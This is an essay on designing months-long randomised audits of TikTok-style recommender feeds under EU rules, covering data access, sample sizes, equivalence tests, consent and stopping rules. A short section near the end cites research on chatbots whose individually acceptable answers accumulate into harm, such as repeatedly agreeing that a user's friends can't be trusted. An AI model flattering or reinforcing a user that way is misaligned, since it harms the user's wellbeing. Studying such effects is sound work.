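TikTok's 2025 risk assessment shows how little an auditor might have to work with. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) mainly criticizes TikTok for measuring the wrong things. The company accepts that repeated viewing of some videos may harm well-being even if each video follows its rules. But it rates this risk only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges and contact with other users. It rates the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

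TikTok supports the lower rating by citing removals of videos that broke its policies on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Its main safeguard against repetition, however, applies to videos that stay on the platform, so removal figures can't show whether someone still gets five sad videos in a row. Isola also points out that TikTok reports how many people use its tools but not what effect the tools have.

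Isola would judge the safeguards by whether they reduce how often and how long users see harmful sequences. That would be a clear improvement, but it would still measure exposure rather than how users feel. Suppose a safeguard cuts the average sequence from ten sad videos to four. Users might feel much better, or they might feel the same because four is enough to upset them. An auditor would have to ask them, preferably with the safeguard assigned at random.

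Article 38 is more useful for studying people, although lawmakers wrote it to give users the choice of a feed without profiling. It let Masciantonio and Gugushvili run their trial of TikTok's personalisation without the company's cooperation. But a feed without profiling can still base its recommendations on the video being watched. On YouTube, signed-out visitors got slightly more angry recommendations than signed-in accounts, so turning off profiling may do little about rabbit holes of angry videos.

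### Data for researchers

Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains the two kinds of access that Article 40 provides. Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask a platform directly for public data, such as public posts. To get internal data, they must apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then makes the request on their behalf. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, handles most of these requests because most very large platforms have their European base in Ireland.

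Public data include what people post but not which posts a particular person saw, so research on changes in users needs access to platforms' internal data. That access has started slowly. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team's request for TikTok data, submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two team members had taken part in a pilot of the process. On 19 February 2026, the team heard that it had failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, it had not adequately shown that it was independent of commercial interests or how it would keep the data secure.

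By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests for data and none had obtained any, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). The Commission and national regulators had met the platforms the day before to help launch the first requests. No study of users' mood or attention appears to have come from the process since.

Strict vetting is reasonable when the data could reveal what someone watches late at night. But a study of gradual change already takes many months, so waiting four months for a refusal makes it much harder to plan, and a research grant could run out before the data arrive.

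Article 40 lets researchers ask for data that a platform already holds, but it doesn't let them order a new experiment or a mood survey. The best request might therefore be for the results of old holdout experiments. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* confirms that research under Article 40 can assess how well a platform's safeguards work. If TikTok had run its holdout in Europe, an approved researcher could have asked for the assignments and the viewing records, and for data on mood only if TikTok had collected them.

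### China and the United States

Since March 2022, China has required recommendation services to let users switch off personalised recommendations. As in Europe, researchers can therefore assign this setting at random. Gong, Li and Zhang asked randomly selected students to turn recommendations off, then measured the students' patience. China's rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction and require many companies to register their algorithms with the government. They have no equivalent of Article 40, so independent researchers can vary the feed but have no right to the platform's records.

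In the United States, most internal evidence has come from lawsuits. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) report in *States probed TikTok for years* that an investigation by 14 state attorneys general led to the release of TikTok's internal communications. Michigan Public (2024) quotes a passage acknowledging that compulsive use interferes with sleep, school or work, and time with loved ones. TikTok replied that the coverage had picked misleading quotes and taken old documents out of context. *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz Lead Letter Demanding Answers From Meta*, published by Senator Britt's office, describes a separate federal case in which the plaintiffs allege that Meta's employees knew of harms to young users, including effects on attention.

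Such documents can show what a company knew or which experiments it ran. Without them, the TikTok holdout might have stayed secret. The documents are weaker evidence of an effect's size, because lawyers choose the passages that help their case and courts keep much of the underlying data sealed. An employee's remark that an app keeps children awake could be based on a large experiment or on watching their own children.

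The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that a US jury has, for the first time, found major social media companies negligent for designing addictive platforms, and awarded US$6 million. The jury had to decide who was responsible for the harm in one case, so its verdict is not an estimate of how feeds affect users on average.

State laws may eventually allow better tests. New York and California both passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for under-18s unless a parent agrees. Neither law makes companies measure users' mood or attention, but researchers could compare teenagers just under 18 with people who have just turned 18. Many people also leave school or home at that age, so researchers would need to make the same comparison in states without such a law to separate out the effect of the feed. If few parents refuse, or if many teenagers lie about their age,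 the effect could be too small to detect.

### Restricting feeds now or waiting

Campaigners want regulators to act before such studies exist. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) calls for binding design rules, citing two Amnesty International studies in which TikTok drew children who engaged with mental health videos into depressive and suicidal content. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also wants platforms to rethink their basic design. In September the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

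One argument for acting now is that the companies control the best evidence. If regulators had to wait for a long randomised trial, a platform could delay any restriction by not running one or by withholding the results.

Trials can also miss rare but severe harm. Suppose a feed lowers the well-being of one user in 1,000 by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. The average falls by 0.001 standard deviations, and a simple comparison would need about 16 million people in each group to detect that reliably. On a platform with 150 million users, the feed would badly affect 150,000 people. A trial that finds no average effect therefore provides little evidence about vulnerable teenagers, the group the Commission worries about most.

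The case for waiting is that a plausible restriction can do harm. Hiding toxic posts, for example, seems to have made people lonelier and more anxious. In the Dutch study, people enjoyed TikTok less when it was less personalised, and the larger European trial found no measurable benefit to mental health. Restrictions can also affect speech. Carville reports that First Amendment concerns led the US House of Representatives to drop a duty to take reasonable care to prevent mental health harms before passing a child safety bill in June. In August, a Senate committee advanced a separate bill that included that duty.

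Much of the disagreement is about which mistake would be worse. A viewer loses very little if a run of 50 videos about hopelessness is broken up unnecessarily, but leaving it alone could do severe harm, so there is a good case for breaking up such runs now, at least for minors. Banning personalised feeds for all adults would take away something many people like, and nobody has yet demonstrated the effects on mood and attention that the ban would be meant to prevent, so it seems reasonable to ask for better evidence first.

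Regulators can also get that evidence by introducing a restriction in stages. They could apply it to a random half of accounts for the first six months, then compare the two halves before extending it. This calls for caution because half of the users would temporarily go without a protection, as some users did in the TikTok holdout. Withholding the measure is easier to defend when nobody knows whether it helps, and when its designers track users' well-being closely enough to stop early if one group does worse.

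## How to design an audit that runs for months

There appears to be no established standard for auditing gradual changes in a platform's users. The design proposed below draws on the existing trials, and someone who weighs their results differently could reasonably choose other numbers. It compares three feeds on one platform and takes about ten months.

### The question and the harm threshold

Before recruiting anyone, the auditors should register one question: after six months on different feeds and then four weeks on the same feed, do the groups still differ in usual mood or sustained attention? Fixing the date in advance stops them from picking whichever survey shows the largest gap. They can also measure patience, boredom and beliefs about strangers, but only to help explain the main result.

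The auditors also have to decide how large a harm must be to count. Even a small fall in mood can matter on a large platform. A fall of 0.05 SD is a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10 with an SD of 2. Suppose a quarter of users have at least moderate symptoms of depression and scores follow a bell curve. If everyone gets worse by 0.05 SD, that share rises to 26.6%. On a platform with 45 million users, the size at which the EU's strictest rules begin, about 700,000 more people would have such symptoms.

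A threshold of 0.05 SD therefore makes sense for a very large platform. An outside team probably can't recruit enough people to detect a harm that small, and should state that it is looking for harms of 0.10 SD or more. The choice of threshold is partly a value judgement. A regulator should make it, after hearing from users, because the platform would benefit from a high threshold.

### Three feeds over ten months

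| Stage | Length | Feed | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-in | 4 weeks | Ordinary feed for everyone | Starting mood and attention, with practice tests |
| Exposure | 26 weeks | Default, non-personalised or reranked, assigned at random | Monthly mood and attention, continuous device logs |
| Common feed | 4 weeks | Non-personalised feed for everyone | Weekly mood, then the main test in week 4 |
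| Follow-up | 8 weeks | Whatever each person chooses | Final survey |

The run-in removes people who would have left early anyway. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 43% of those who installed the extension removed it within a week, before it had changed anyone's feed. Stray and colleagues assigned people to groups at enrolment but left every feed unaltered for at least 14 days. During those two weeks they also slowed the page gradually so that participants wouldn't notice a sudden delay. Assigning people to groups only after a month-long run-in would exclude more early dropouts, but the results would then apply only to people willing to stay that long.

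Comparing the default feed with the non-personalised one shows what personalisation does. The reranked feed stays personalised but moves hostile and despairing posts down and breaks up long runs of them. It doesn't hide them, because hiding toxic posts seems to have made people lonelier. If both alternatives improve mood equally, a regulator could ask for reranking, the milder change. If only the non-personalised feed helps, the harm probably comes from something else about personalisation, such as longer viewing. People in all three groups can use their feed for as long as they like, since longer viewing is one way a feed might affect them.

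Six months should be long enough for most effects on behaviour to develop, if platforms' experience is a guide. Effects on mood and attention could take longer, but more participants would drop out of a longer trial.

The post-period test uses the common feed. Waiting four weeks lets any annoyance about the switch fade, but it also lets a real shift fade. At the adaptation speed in the worked example, only 24% of a shift would remain by then, so a shift of 0.20 SD would appear as about 0.05 SD. The weekly mood surveys would show how quickly the gap closes.

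A harder problem is that most participants will have used the default feed for years. Six months without it may not reverse a change it has already caused, as the experiment on X suggests for political opinions. The auditors should recruit as many new users as they can and report new users' results separately. A platform could do better by assigning people to a feed on the day they join.

### How many people the audit needs

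For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% level, each group needs this many people:

n = 15.7 / d²

The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate, the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of finding a real effect, and the 2 accounts for random error in both groups' averages. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

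A baseline measure reduces the number. People who are cheerful before the trial tend to be cheerful afterwards too, and the auditors can subtract this predictable part of the differences between them. If the correlation between the two measurements is r, the number needed falls to:

n × (1 − r²)

An audit needs fewer participants if the analysis adjusts for each person's survey score from the run-in, the period before the experiment starts. If run-in scores have a correlation of 0.7 with final scores, the audit needs 51% of the participants it would need without the adjustment. With a correlation of 0.5, it needs 75%. Averaging several run-in surveys should raise the correlation, because one bad day would then affect the baseline less.

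Dropout, however, increases the number of people the auditors have to enrol. If only 40% complete the main test, about the share of the Challenge's sample that answered its final survey, the auditors have to enrol two and a half times as many people as the test requires.

| Effect to detect | Per group, no baseline | Per group, baseline correlated at 0.7 | Enrolled per group if 40% finish |
|---|---|---|---|
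| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 3,200 | 8,000 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 0.15 SD | 700 | 360 | 890 |

The audit has two main outcomes, mood and attention, and testing both raises the risk of a false alarm. Testing each at the 2.5% level corrects for this but raises the constant in the sample-size formula from 15.7 to 19.0. Rounded up, each group then needs 1,000 people to finish for a threshold of 0.10 SD, or 4,000 for 0.05 SD. An unreliable attention test would require more people.

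Dropout can also hide the harm. Suppose a feed lowers the mood of 50 people in a group of 1,000 by 4 points out of 10 and doesn't affect the others. The group's average falls by 0.2 points, or 0.10 SD. If those 50 people delete the app and stop answering surveys, the remaining 950 will show no change. Auditors should therefore keep surveying people who leave the platform and count them in their assigned group.

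### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that a feed is harmless, because a small or badly run trial will often produce one. To rule out a harm, the auditors need to show that the data are incompatible with an effect as large as the threshold. This is called an equivalence test. The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and check whether all of it lies inside the threshold. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because the method consists of two tests, one in each direction, each with a 5% error rate.)

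These invented results use a threshold of 0.05 SD. Positive numbers mean that mood got worse.

| Estimated harm | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 SD | 0.06 to 0.12 | Harm above the threshold |
| 0.03 SD | 0.01 to 0.045 | Some harm, but below the threshold |
| 0.00 SD | −0.03 to 0.03 | Harm above the threshold ruled out |
| 0.02 SD | −0.04 to 0.08 | Inconclusive |

A conventional test would call both of the last two results "not significant", although only one of them is reassuring.

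In the Challenge, for example, Stray and colleagues estimated that the five rankers together had an effect on well-being of −0.003 SD, with a standard error of 0.019. The 90% interval is −0.003 ± 1.645 × 0.019, or about −0.034 to 0.028. This rules out an average effect of 0.05 SD in either direction, but not one of 0.03 SD. Of the individual rankers, only the one that lowered toxic posts passes the test at 0.05 SD, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.047. The estimates for the other four were also close to zero, but too imprecise to pass.

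In the experiment on X, by contrast, switching the algorithm on had no significant effect on life satisfaction, but the 90% interval includes a decline of about 0.09 SD, so the result should count as inconclusive.

If the true effect is zero, an equivalence test with 80% power needs 17.1/d² people per group, where d is now the threshold. With the same baseline measure, this is about 870 people for a threshold of 0.10 SD and 3,490 for 0.05 SD, so the targets of 1,000 and 4,000 are enough. But if the feed does a little harm, the test needs many more people. If the true harm is 0.03 SD, showing that it is below 0.05 SD would take about 15,800 people per group, because the auditors would have to distinguish two values only 0.02 SD apart. The auditors should agree beforehand what the regulator will do if the result is inconclusive.

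### What the Prosocial Ranking Challenge went through

The Challenge is the best guide to whether outsiders could run such an audit. These are its numbers at each stage.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Started the screening survey | 255,449 |
| Qualified to take part | 90,700 |
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Included in the analysis | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the election | 5,700 |
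| Answered the final survey | 3,739 |

The team had hoped as many as 12,000 people would complete the final survey. Recruitment cost more than $400,000, or at least $107 per final response. *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, the organisers' own account, reports that they had budgeted $20 per installation. But social media advertisements during an election campaign cost them $50 to $90 per installation, so they turned to market research companies. The software cost another $400,000 or more, and the whole project cost almost $1 million.

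More money would not necessarily have helped. Stray and colleagues believe they had essentially used up the American market research industry's capacity for a few weeks. An audit with three groups and a threshold of 0.05 SD would need to enroll 30,000 people if 40% completed it, more than three times the Challenge's sample. Recruitment has fallen short in other projects too. *Rally and WebScience* (2022), which describes a platform for research through web browsers, quotes a researcher who hoped for 100,000 users and enrolled about 5,000.

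Money would probably be better spent on keeping participants than on recruiting more. By 10 January, about four months after most people had enrolled, 56% of the Challenge's sample still had the extension. If people kept leaving at that rate, about a third would remain at the main test of a ten-month audit. The Challenge's final responses equalled 71% of its remaining users. At that ratio, 23% of the original group would finish the audit.

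An audit that needs 3,000 people to finish would have to enroll about 13,000 if 23% complete it, but only 5,000 if 60% do. At $43 each, roughly what the Challenge spent on recruitment per person analysed, the difference is about $345,000. The auditors could instead spend that money on the 5,000, at $69 each, for the same total cost. The Challenge offered $5 for each follow-up survey, later raised to $10 for people who hadn't answered the pre-election survey. Larger payments might not raise completion to 60%, but the savings on recruitment clearly leave room to try them. Stray and colleagues also found that many people were confused about when they would be paid, and said they would send monthly updates if they ran the trial again.

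The extension couldn't alter phone apps, which is a bigger problem than dropout. Suppose an extension reaches a tenth of a person's feed use and its effect is proportional to that share. If changing the whole feed would improve mood by 0.10 SD, the improvement in the trial would be 0.01 SD. Detecting that would take 157,000 people per group, or about 80,000 with a good baseline measure, which is more than any campaign could recruit.

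Outside auditors have two ways to change the feeds people see on phones. EU users can turn off personalisation in their apps, which gives auditors a default group and a non-personalised group but no reranked group. The Challenge's organisers also report a proof of concept for altering feeds on Android phones, which could provide the reranked group if it works at scale.

Participants may also switch personalisation back on, especially if they find the popular videos dull. If 30% did so right away, the average effect would shrink by 30%, and the audit would need about twice as many people to detect it. Checking the setting every week and paying people to keep personalisation off would be much cheaper than doubling the sample.

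### When the feeds change during the trial

A platform may change its ranking several times in six months. The comparison between groups would still be fair, as with Meta's emergency changes in 2020, but readers would need to know which versions of the feed the comparison covered.

If the platform cooperates, the auditors could keep the default group on a fixed version of the algorithm, apart from urgent safety fixes. Otherwise, they can score the posts in that group's feeds every day for hostility, sadness and repetition. A sudden jump in any score on a day without major news would suggest that the ranking had changed, and automated accounts running fixed scripts could help confirm it. The auditors should decide beforehand how to analyse the periods before and after such a change.

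The auditors' own ranker can also change. The Challenge's Diverse Approval ranker, which inserted posts meant to interest both parties, began with a minimum of 15% political and social posts. Its designers raised this to 20% after a week and lowered it nine days later. They then widened the range of news sources and, after the election, shortened the maximum age of inserted posts from five days to one. Starting around 12 January, while people were answering the final survey, another ranker served outdated posts because a program had failed.

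These were sensible repairs in a difficult project, but they make it less clear what the trial tested. A month-long pilot would catch some of these problems. It might also have revealed the flaw that led the team to drop a classifier meant to recognise nuance, which was mostly responding to the length of comments. Other faults appear only at full scale, such as the bug that limited reminder emails for the pre-election survey to a third of participants until the day before the election.

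### A standing panel of newsletter readers

Much of the Challenge's expense came from building everything for a single trial. POPROX, a research platform for news recommendation, offers a permanent alternative. It came out of a $2 million project funded by the US National Science Foundation, according to *POPROX Brings Recommender-Systems Experiments Out of the Offline Lab*. Subscribers receive a daily email of Associated Press stories chosen for them by an algorithm, and have already agreed to take part in research. Researchers can therefore assign some of them to different versions of the email without recruiting anyone (*Conducting Recommender Systems User Studies Using POPROX*, 2025).

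When researchers run a newsletter platform, they control the whole recommender, so no company can change it halfway through, and the newsletter reaches phones as easily as computers. They can also observe readers for months before an experiment starts, which would provide a good baseline.

Survey answers are harder to get. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe a short weekly questionnaire that rotates through topics over five weeks. Very few subscribers answer it, and the team is considering paying them to respond. The questions are mainly about the newsletter and what readers get from it, so an audit would have to add measures of mood and attention.

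The larger limitation is that a daily email differs greatly from an endless video feed. It ends, it has no autoplay, and many readers only skim the headlines. A finding that personalised news emails don't affect mood would be weak evidence about TikTok. POPROX would be more useful for testing the method. Higley and colleagues know of little or no published research on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect users' experience, or how long the effect lasts after the change ends. An experiment with a common-feed period could begin to answer both questions at modest cost.

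### An index of "cognitive drift"

A cheaper kind of audit would use no surveys. In *Auditing cognitive drift in AI-driven recommendation* (2025), Li and Zhu propose an index for tracking "cognitive drift", their term for the slow resetting of people's cognitive baselines by what algorithms show them. This is close to a baseline shift, so it matters what the index measures.

They applied it to health videos from a short-video platform, grouped into successive rounds. The index is the average of three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

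- Emotional drift: how much the average emotional tone of the videos changes from one round to the next
- Tag homogeneity: how much the videos in a round share the same tags
- Selective salience: how far clicks and viewing time concentrate on a few of four content categories

The first two measures describe the videos, not the viewers. Suppose tone runs from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). A feed that shows only gloomy videos, with an average tone of 0.2 in every round, has an emotional drift of zero. A feed that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 has a drift of 0.2, although a viewer would probably find it far less depressing.

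The third number, selective salience, is calculated from behaviour. If 70% of attention goes to one category and 10% to each of the other three, it is 0.36. But someone may watch mostly exercise advice because they have a sore back, without any change in how they think. The data also came from public pages and didn't follow individuals over time.

Li and Zhu found that the index was highest for videos reached through recommendations alone, lower when recommendations followed a search, and lowest for videos people had searched for. The index did not rise systematically over 300 rounds. This is evidence that recommendations and searches lead to different patterns of content and attention, but it doesn't show that anyone's baseline moved. Li and Zhu make no causal claims about individuals, and they recommend studies that follow people over time.

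They also suggest index levels at which a platform should act, such as 0.60 for a notice explaining why a video appeared and 0.80 for temporary limits on emotional content. They based these levels on simulations, not on measured harm. In an audit, the index could help confirm that the three groups had different feeds, but a low score couldn't replace asking people how they feel.

### Proposals for tracking the effects of AI systems

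Researchers have recently proposed similar long-term studies for AI systems, especially chatbots. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that a series of acceptable answers can still harm someone, for example by repeatedly agreeing that their friends can't be trusted. They want evaluators to define harmful outcomes in advance, measure people before and during use, and follow up afterwards.

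They also warn against treating every association as an effect. In a four-week randomised study they cite, the type of chatbot conversation people were assigned made no significant difference to the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to fare worse. It would have been hard to tell from an audit that only tracked users whether heavy use had caused the worse outcomes.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* notes that diary studies and panels are hard to run on a large scale, and that it is hard to attribute a change in someone's life to a particular behaviour of a model. Random assignment can deal with the problem of attribution but not the problem of scale. Neither paper sets a sample size or a harm threshold, so they support the general approach but don't supply a protocol. Li and colleagues suggest matching the amount of evidence to how a product is used, with less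 for a simple tool than for a personal adviser. By that standard, a feed that people open every day for years should face a demanding test.

### Consent and privacy

Auditors need participants' informed consent before changing their feeds and asking about their mental health. The auditors can't tell participants which feed they have, because someone who learns that they have the "calmer" feed may report feeling calmer. But they can tell participants that their feed may change in ways that could affect their mood, and that they can leave at any time and keep the money they have earned. The Challenge told people that it would make small changes to what they saw, without naming the changes. Participants who turn off personalisation themselves will know which group they are in, so the auditors should give more weight to the attention tests and reading tasks in that comparison.

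*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), by contrast, describes an internal audit of a news app's ordinary records. The company didn't ask users for separate consent, and only authorised staff could see the data. This arrangement is easier to defend when nobody changes the feed or contacts users, but outsiders can't check the underlying records. The paper explains that publishing them could identify people by when they read particular stories, even without their names, so it offers code and summary tables instead.

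The Challenge's extension recorded 196 million items from participants' feeds. Many of these must have come from friends and strangers who never agreed to take part. A ten-month audit could reduce the intrusion by scoring each post as it arrives and then deleting the text. The auditors couldn't later rescore the deleted posts with a better classifier, but they could keep a small sample from public accounts for checking. They should also store mood answers separately from viewing records, and let analysts combine the two only on a secure system.

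### Vulnerable users and the duty to stop

The people most at risk are also the ones auditors most need to study. Excluding everyone with depression would make the trial safer, but a reassuring result would provide no evidence about them. A reasonable compromise is to include adults with mild or moderate symptoms, check on them more often, and refer anyone in crisis to care instead of enrolling them. Minors should take part only if they and a parent both consent, and no group should lose a safeguard that the platform already provides.

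An audit needs to include enough vulnerable people to detect effects among them. If three in ten of the 1,000 finishers in each group have at least moderate symptoms, the audit can reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 SD or larger among them. If recruiters raised their share to half of each group, the threshold would fall to about 0.13 SD. The auditors could then weight the answers so that the overall average reflects the platform's users.

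Stray and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and consent from every participant, but they describe no rule for stopping the trial if well-being fell. The later finding that hiding toxic posts increased anxiety and depression shows why an audit needs such a rule, even for a change that everyone expects to help.

The audit needs separate rules for individuals and groups. If a participant reports suicidal thoughts or a sharp rise in symptoms, a clinician should contact them that day and offer them help and a way out of the trial. Staff therefore have to read answers to such questions as they arrive, rather than waiting until the analysis begins.

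An independent board should compare symptoms between the groups every month. Six checks at the usual 5% level could produce a false alarm up to 26% of the time, so the board needs a stricter standard. It could stop an alternative feed if symptoms are higher than in the default group and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. With 1,000 people per group and a good baseline measure, the board would stop at a difference of about 0.07 SD. A single check would catch a true difference of 0.15 SD about 99% of the time, and one of 0.10 SD about 79% of the time. The board should also be able to stop earlier if several people come to serious harm.

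The right response is less obvious if the default feed turns out to be the harmful one, because stopping the trial would return everyone to it. The board should instead offer all participants the better feed and tell the regulator immediately, even though this would end the comparison early.

### With and without the platform's help

| | Outside audit | Audit with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Volunteers, mostly existing users | Randomly invited users, including new ones |
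| Non-personalised feed | A setting that participants change themselves | Assigned directly and checked automatically |
| Reranked feed | Desktop browsers, perhaps Android phones | Every device |
| Realistic threshold | 0.10 SD | 0.05 SD |
| Common feed | Non-personalised setting for everyone | Identical posts for everyone |
| Changes in ranking | Inferred from what feeds contain | Recorded, or prevented |
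| Main risk | Too few people finish | The company influences the result |

The company's cooperation would solve most of the practical problems, but it would also give the company several ways to influence the result. The company could suggest a short trial, choose a questionnaire that is poor at detecting change, or improve the default feed for six months. The auditors should therefore publish the plan before the trial, make the random assignments themselves and receive survey answers directly from participants. The company could check the final report for private data and factual errors, but it should have no power to delay or block it. The auditors should be paid through a regulator, so that they don't lose their next contract over an unwelcome result.

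Outside funding can still leave conflicts of interest. Google's Jigsaw unit helped fund the two arms of the Challenge that used Jigsaw's classifiers, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. Stray and colleagues disclosed this and registered their analysis in advance, and Google owns none of the three platforms in the trial. But if an audit could lead to a fine, nobody who built one of the feeds should analyse the results.

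An outside team could start now with two groups of EU users, one on the default feed and the other with personalisation turned off in their phone apps. If 60% of participants finish, the team would need to enrol about 3,300 people, roughly a third of the Challenge's sample. This trial could detect a lasting shift of 0.10 SD, but it couldn't rule out a harm of 0.05 SD or test a reranked feed. Finding a lasting shift would give a regulator good reason to press the platform for the larger trial.
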